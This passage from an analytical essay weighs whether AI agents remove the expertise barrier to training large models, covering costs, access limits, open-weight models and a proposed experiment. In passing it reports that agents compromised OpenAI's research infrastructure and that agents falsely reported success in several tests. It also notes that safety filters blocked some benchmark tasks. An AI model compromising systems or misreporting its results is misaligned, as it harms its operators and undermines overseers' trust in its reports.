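This is the only evidence here from a company with very large clusters, and it suggests that agents can take over a real part of the daily work. It's less useful for judging what a beginner could do, because a beginner would have the agents without people like OpenAI's researchers, who know which jobs are safe to hand over and when to step in. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The report also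 relied on an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded.

Outside evaluators also see fast progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organisation METR, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason, which Epoch AI had pointed out in June, is that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear sign of success or failure.

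### Who gains more

Small groups have more gaps in expertise for agents to fill, so they could easily gain more per person. But this might not bring them much closer to the frontier. Suppose a newcomer wastes 60% of its compute on mistakes, and a leader with 50 times as much compute wastes 10%. The leader then gets 50 × 0.9/0.4, or about 112 times as much useful training. If agents cut the newcomer's waste to 20% and the leader's to 5%, the ratio falls to 50 × 0.95/0.8, or about 59. In this invented example, the newcomer's useful training doubles while the leader's grows only 6%, but a large gap remains, nearly all of it because the leader has more chips.

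The leaders can also use their compute to run agents. Epoch AI suggested in April that companies with the most compute could run more of the best models on their own research, which might widen their lead even if the ratio of their chips to their rivals' stayed the same. It thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The leaders also have stronger unreleased models, and years of logs to give those models.

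Agents are expensive at the rate leading labs use them. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. Over six months, a team of 13 like Arcee's would spend about $1 million at the August median and $12 million at the $7,000 rate, compared with the $20 million Arcee spent in total.

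Customers may not get the best model even if they can pay. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* reports that the safety filters on Fable 5, the version sold to the public, blocked the tasks in one programming benchmark, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos model scored 84% to 93% on it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that programs using the model directly got a refusal when a request was blocked, while Anthropic's own apps passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded that switch in a separate log, so a user could easily have missed it. Neither source shows that the filters stop ordinary training work, but a company that wanted to stop such work could use similar filters or close the customer's account.

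A group can avoid such access limits by using an open-weight model, with very little loss of performance on PostTrainBench. With the same tool, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored within about a point of Opus 4.8. With TrainExplorer, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, though Sol might have scored higher still if it had also used TrainExplorer. Access limits are therefore a weak defence against small training jobs. They could matter more for long, difficult work on large clusters, where agents that are several months behind might be unable to do the job at all.

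AI agents also pose a greater risk to inexperienced teams. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a system used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI had security staff who could rebuild the environment, but a start-up or a small national laboratory might not even notice the compromise.

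### Whether the barrier disappears or moves

People who expect agents to remove the know-how barrier can point to fast-rising scores. Agents doubled their progress on PostTrainBench in eight months and their unaided success on OpenAI's shorter tasks in seven. Followers mostly need methods that already exist, and an open-weight agent can read every published one. The best reply is that the public scores come from short jobs with a clear measure of success, while the good results at a large company come from agents surrounded by experts. A beginner has neither, and would have to trust agents that falsely reported success in several of these tests. The ability to catch such false reports is much of the know-how a beginner lacks.

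The other conclusion is that agents make compute and private data the barrier instead of expertise. If every developer can rent or download much the same skill, the ones with the most chips and the best records will get the most from it. However, agents can also produce records. A team with a few hundred chips could have agents cause failures on purpose, as Meta's engineers did, and learn from the results. A government that has already bought a large cluster would be held back only by a lack of private data, and it might manage without the leaders' data if it was content to be a year behind.

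An experiment could separate these possibilities. Four teams would each get 2,048 chips for two weeks and the same public recipe. One team would consist of veterans and the other three of good engineers who had never worked on a large run. Of these three, one would work without agents, one would have open-weight agents, and one would have the same agents plus a leading company's old logs. The organisers would plant faults in every run, including some that raise no error and some that appear only at that scale. They would have to invent new faults, since agents may have read about the famous ones. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $5.5 million in total.

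If the newcomers with ordinary agents wasted about as little compute as the veterans and caught as many faults, agents would have removed most of the barrier at that scale. If only the team with the logs matched the veterans, the remaining barrier would be access to private data. If both teams lost weeks to faults that the veterans caught in a day, training would still depend on people who had done it before.
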